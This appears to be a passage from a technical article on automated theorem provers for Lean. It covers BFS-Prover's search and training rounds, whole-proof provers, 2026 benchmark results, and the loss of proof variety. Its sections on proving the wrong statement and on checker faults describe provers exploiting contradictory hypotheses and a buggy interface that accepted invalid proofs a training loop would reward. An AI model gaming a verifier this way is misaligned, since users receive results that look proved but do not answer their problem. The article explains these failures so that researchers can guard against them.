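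NanoProof shows that the same design works with much less computation, though far less well. Its network has a billion parameters, and its reinforcement learning took 45 hours on four accelerators. It proved 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems within 16 attempts. Kripner and Straka estimate that AlphaProof used more than ten thousand times as much computation, so it is hard to tell from AlphaProof's results how much came from the search and how much from scale.

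### Ten rounds of BFS-Prover

BFS-Prover, from ByteDance, is an open-weight system that trains on proofs found by tree search, and it has no value network. In *BFS-Prover* (Xin, Xi and colleagues, 2025), the search always expands the partial proof with the highest score

score = [log p(a_1 | s_1) + … + log p(a_L | s_L)] / L^α

Here p(a_t | s_t) is the probability the policy gives tactic a_t when the goals are s_t, and L is the number of tactics so far. With α = 0, long proofs are at a disadvantage because every tactic lowers the sum. A path of two tactics with probability 0.3 each scores −2.41 and beats a path of six with probability 0.6 each, which scores −3.07. With α = 0.5, the scores are −1.70 and −1.25, and the longer path wins. Xin, Xi and colleagues used α = 0 during training and α = 0.5 for their main tests.

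They began with about 900,000 statements without proofs and repeated the following steps for ten rounds:

1. A search that considers only the policy's most probable tactics looks for easy theorems. Any that it proves leave the collection, and their proofs do not become training data.
2. A second search samples tactics at random and tries the remaining statements. The tactics on successful paths join the training set, and the proved statements leave the collection.
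3. A fresh copy of the base model trains on the successful tactics from all rounds so far.

One round of DPO followed the tenth round. Each pair consisted of a tactic from a finished proof and a tactic that caused a Lean error at the same point. Unlike pairs built from Q-values, these never teach the policy to reject a sound step because it is difficult. With 2,048 search passes per problem, DPO raised the miniF2F score only from 70.38% to 70.83%, or about one more problem solved.

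Increasing the search from 64 passes to 2,048 raised the score by about 6 points, a little over one point per doubling, so each added pass helped less. Combining several search settings gave 72.95%, the best published result in early 2025. Two earlier provers with value networks had scored 65.9% and 68.4%, but the three systems differed in training data and search budget, so the comparison doesn't show that a value network is useless.

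### Provers that write the whole proof

The main alternative is to have a language model write a complete proof and send it to Lean only at the end. Lean doesn't give the model the intermediate goals along the way, so the model has to track them itself. Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, combined this approach with tree search. Their model writes a full proof, Lean finds the first error, and the model continues from the part that worked, with a tree search choosing where to resume. They used the search only for testing, where it raised the miniF2F score from 60.2% to 63.5%. For training they sampled whole proofs and gave each a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not, so they needed no reward model.

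A year later, provers that wrote whole proofs without tree search had taken the lead. The table compares Goedel-Prover-V2, one of the strongest, with BFS-Prover and its successor. The successor's figures come from Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL*.

| Prover | Published | Method | Effort per problem | miniF2F test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFS-Prover, 7B | February 2025 | Tree search over tactics | 2,048 passes | 70.8 |
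| BFS-Prover-V2, 32B | September 2025 | Tree search over tactics | Several searches combined | 86.1 |
| BFS-Prover-V2, 32B, with planner | September 2025 | A general model sets subgoals for the search | Several searches combined | 95.1 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | August 2025 | Whole proofs | 32 attempts | 88.1 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | August 2025 | Whole proofs | 8,192 attempts | 92.2 |

Goedel-Prover-V2 solved more problems with 32 attempts than BFS-Prover-V2 did without a planner, but an attempt means something different in each system. One pass of BFS-Prover can involve 1,200 short calls to the model, whereas Goedel-Prover-V2 reasons at length and then writes the entire proof. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether small models with search can compete with large general models when both use the same amount of computation.

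The two approaches also produce different proofs. For one competition problem about a function defined in terms of itself, BFS-Prover-V2 found a proof with a single tactic. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which writes whole proofs, calculated the intermediate values one by one in more than 2,000 lines. Because BFS-Prover-V2 receives the result of each tactic, it can test a powerful automatic one immediately.

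### Where provers stood in late 2026

By 2026, miniF2F was too easy to separate the best systems, so researchers turned to newer and harder problems. Seed-Prover, which also writes its proofs without this kind of search, had solved all but one of the test problems (99.6%) in 2025. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports results on the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12.

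Numina-Lean-Agent gives Claude Code, a general programming agent, tools for working in Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes several systems of this kind as competitive with specialized provers on standard benchmarks, although their models had no further training for the task. Strong general models can therefore now reach the top of these benchmarks without a training loop devoted to Lean.

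Tree search is still used as one component of larger systems. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, combines MCTS with informal reasoning and reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes an agent in which Gemini 3.1 Pro drafts a proof outline with gaps and can call AlphaProof to search for the missing parts. The planner in BFS-Prover-V2 divides the work similarly, and adding it raised the score by 9 points. A general model is presumably better at choosing the main idea, while the search is good at short, exact subproblems.

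Some agents now formalize research mathematics. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports complete Lean proofs for all seven target theorems in two papers on problems posed by Paul Erdős, with 258 lemmas and theorems in total. Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours. Formalizing these papers is a stronger achievement than a miniF2F score, but the agent starts from an existing proof in ordinary language.

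### Proving the wrong statement

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement means the same thing as the original problem. Small details can change the meaning. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so (n − 1) + 1 = n is false when n is the natural number 0. A translation can also contain hypotheses that contradict each other, such as x > 5 and x < 3. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover can then "solve" even a very hard problem in a step or two.

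The resulting proof is valid, so it adds no false reasoning to the training data. But the loop uses search on statements that nobody intended, and it may teach the policy to look for contradictions instead of doing the mathematics. For a user who wants a particular problem solved, a proof of the wrong statement is as useless as a false positive, and harder to notice because Lean has accepted it.

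Human translation is safer but not perfect. People formalized the miniF2F benchmark, and later researchers still had to correct errors in its Lean version. *LeanMarathon* supplies the target theorems in a separate file, so the agent does not decide what it has to prove. That works for seven theorems but not for 80 million. The accuracy of the translations in training sets of that size depends on a language model.

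### Faults in the checking software

The kernel is only one part of the software that connects a prover to Lean, and the other parts can have faults. Kripner and Straka used the Lean REPL, a common interface that lets a program apply one tactic at a time. An early version did not pass every new piece of a proof to the kernel. On the miniF2F validation set, which has 244 problems, this version accepted 12 invalid proofs from their prover. Counting them would have added about 5 percentage points to the score.

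In the published example, the theorem is true, but the proof has a gap that Lean cannot fill. It is the formal equivalent of a right answer with faulty reasoning, and a training loop would have rewarded it. A search that tries thousands of tactics will come across such flawed proofs by accident, and training on them as successes then makes the model produce more of them.

The developers of the interface fixed the fault in April 2025 by checking the whole proof after every tactic, but the interface then rejected valid proofs instead. When a proof split into separate branches, each branch looked unfinished while the interface was checking the other. Kripner and Straka check only the piece that each tactic adds. They also export every finished proof and run it through Lean directly. This last check takes little compute, and any loop of this kind should include it before a proof enters the training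 set.

Updates to Lean can also break valid proofs. A reader of the AlphaProof paper copied one of its proofs into a newer version of Lean and got an error because one tactic had changed. Such failures reduce the training data but do not add incorrect proofs to it.

### Easy statements and fixed habits

Lean accepts correct proofs of easy and hard theorems alike, so easy theorems would soon dominate the data if a loop trained on everything it could prove. All the systems here counteract this. BFS-Prover discards theorems that its most predictable search can prove. For reinforcement learning, Xin, Ren and colleagues chose about 4,500 statements that their model proved only some of the time. NanoProof tries a theorem less often after proving it several times in a row, failing repeatedly, or finding a one-tactic proof.

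Choosing better problems does not keep the proofs varied. Xin, Zheng and colleagues ran BFS-Prover-V2 on about 3 million statements, with roughly 10 million tree searches per round. After several rounds, the scores stopped rising. They attribute this to an entrenched "style" of proof, in which the policy kept using the same kinds of tactic and no longer found the new approaches that harder theorems needed. Every proof in the training data had passed Lean's check, so false positives cannot explain the plateau.

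They use two remedies. First, in each round they leave out of the training data any tactics to which the policy gave a very high or very low probability. They argue that the improbable ones are mostly needlessly complicated, but by the reasoning about rare outputs in the previous section, removing them could also narrow the range of proofs. Second, when progress stops, the current prover solves all the old problems again, usually with shorter proofs, and a fresh copy of the base model trains on a strictly filtered selection of them. The score drops at first, then rises above its previous peak.

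This recovery is good evidence that resets help, but only indirect evidence about variety, because Xin, Zheng and colleagues measured success rates and did not count different proofs of the same theorem. The original BFS-Prover may have been less prone to the problem, since it kept the data from all rounds and started from the base model each time, whereas BFS-Prover-V2 often continued from its latest version. Xin, Xi and colleagues report that their policy kept using both short and long tactics, and that the average proof grew from 10.2 tactics in an earlier round to 16.7 in a later one. But tactic length is a crude measure of variety, and proofs would get longer anyway as the easier theorems left the collection.

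The result in DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 is more hopeful, because reinforcement learning raised the success rate at every number of attempts tested, small and large. With 128 attempts per problem, the score rose from 50.4% to 51.6% on miniF2F and from 15.9% to 18.2% on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems. These are small gains from a single stage of training, so they do not show what would happen over many rounds.

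Repetition also affects individual searches. In NanoProof, 32% of the nodes had fewer tactics to try than intended because the policy wrote the same tactic more than once. Forcing the sampled tactics to begin differently raised the success rate by 2 percentage points in small searches.

The loss of variety would be easier to measure in formal proofs than in ordinary text. Lean reports the exact goals after every tactic, and NanoProof already detects when two goals differ only in the names or order of their parts. Researchers could use the same comparison to count how many of a policy's proofs of a theorem pass through different goals, and repeat the count after each round.
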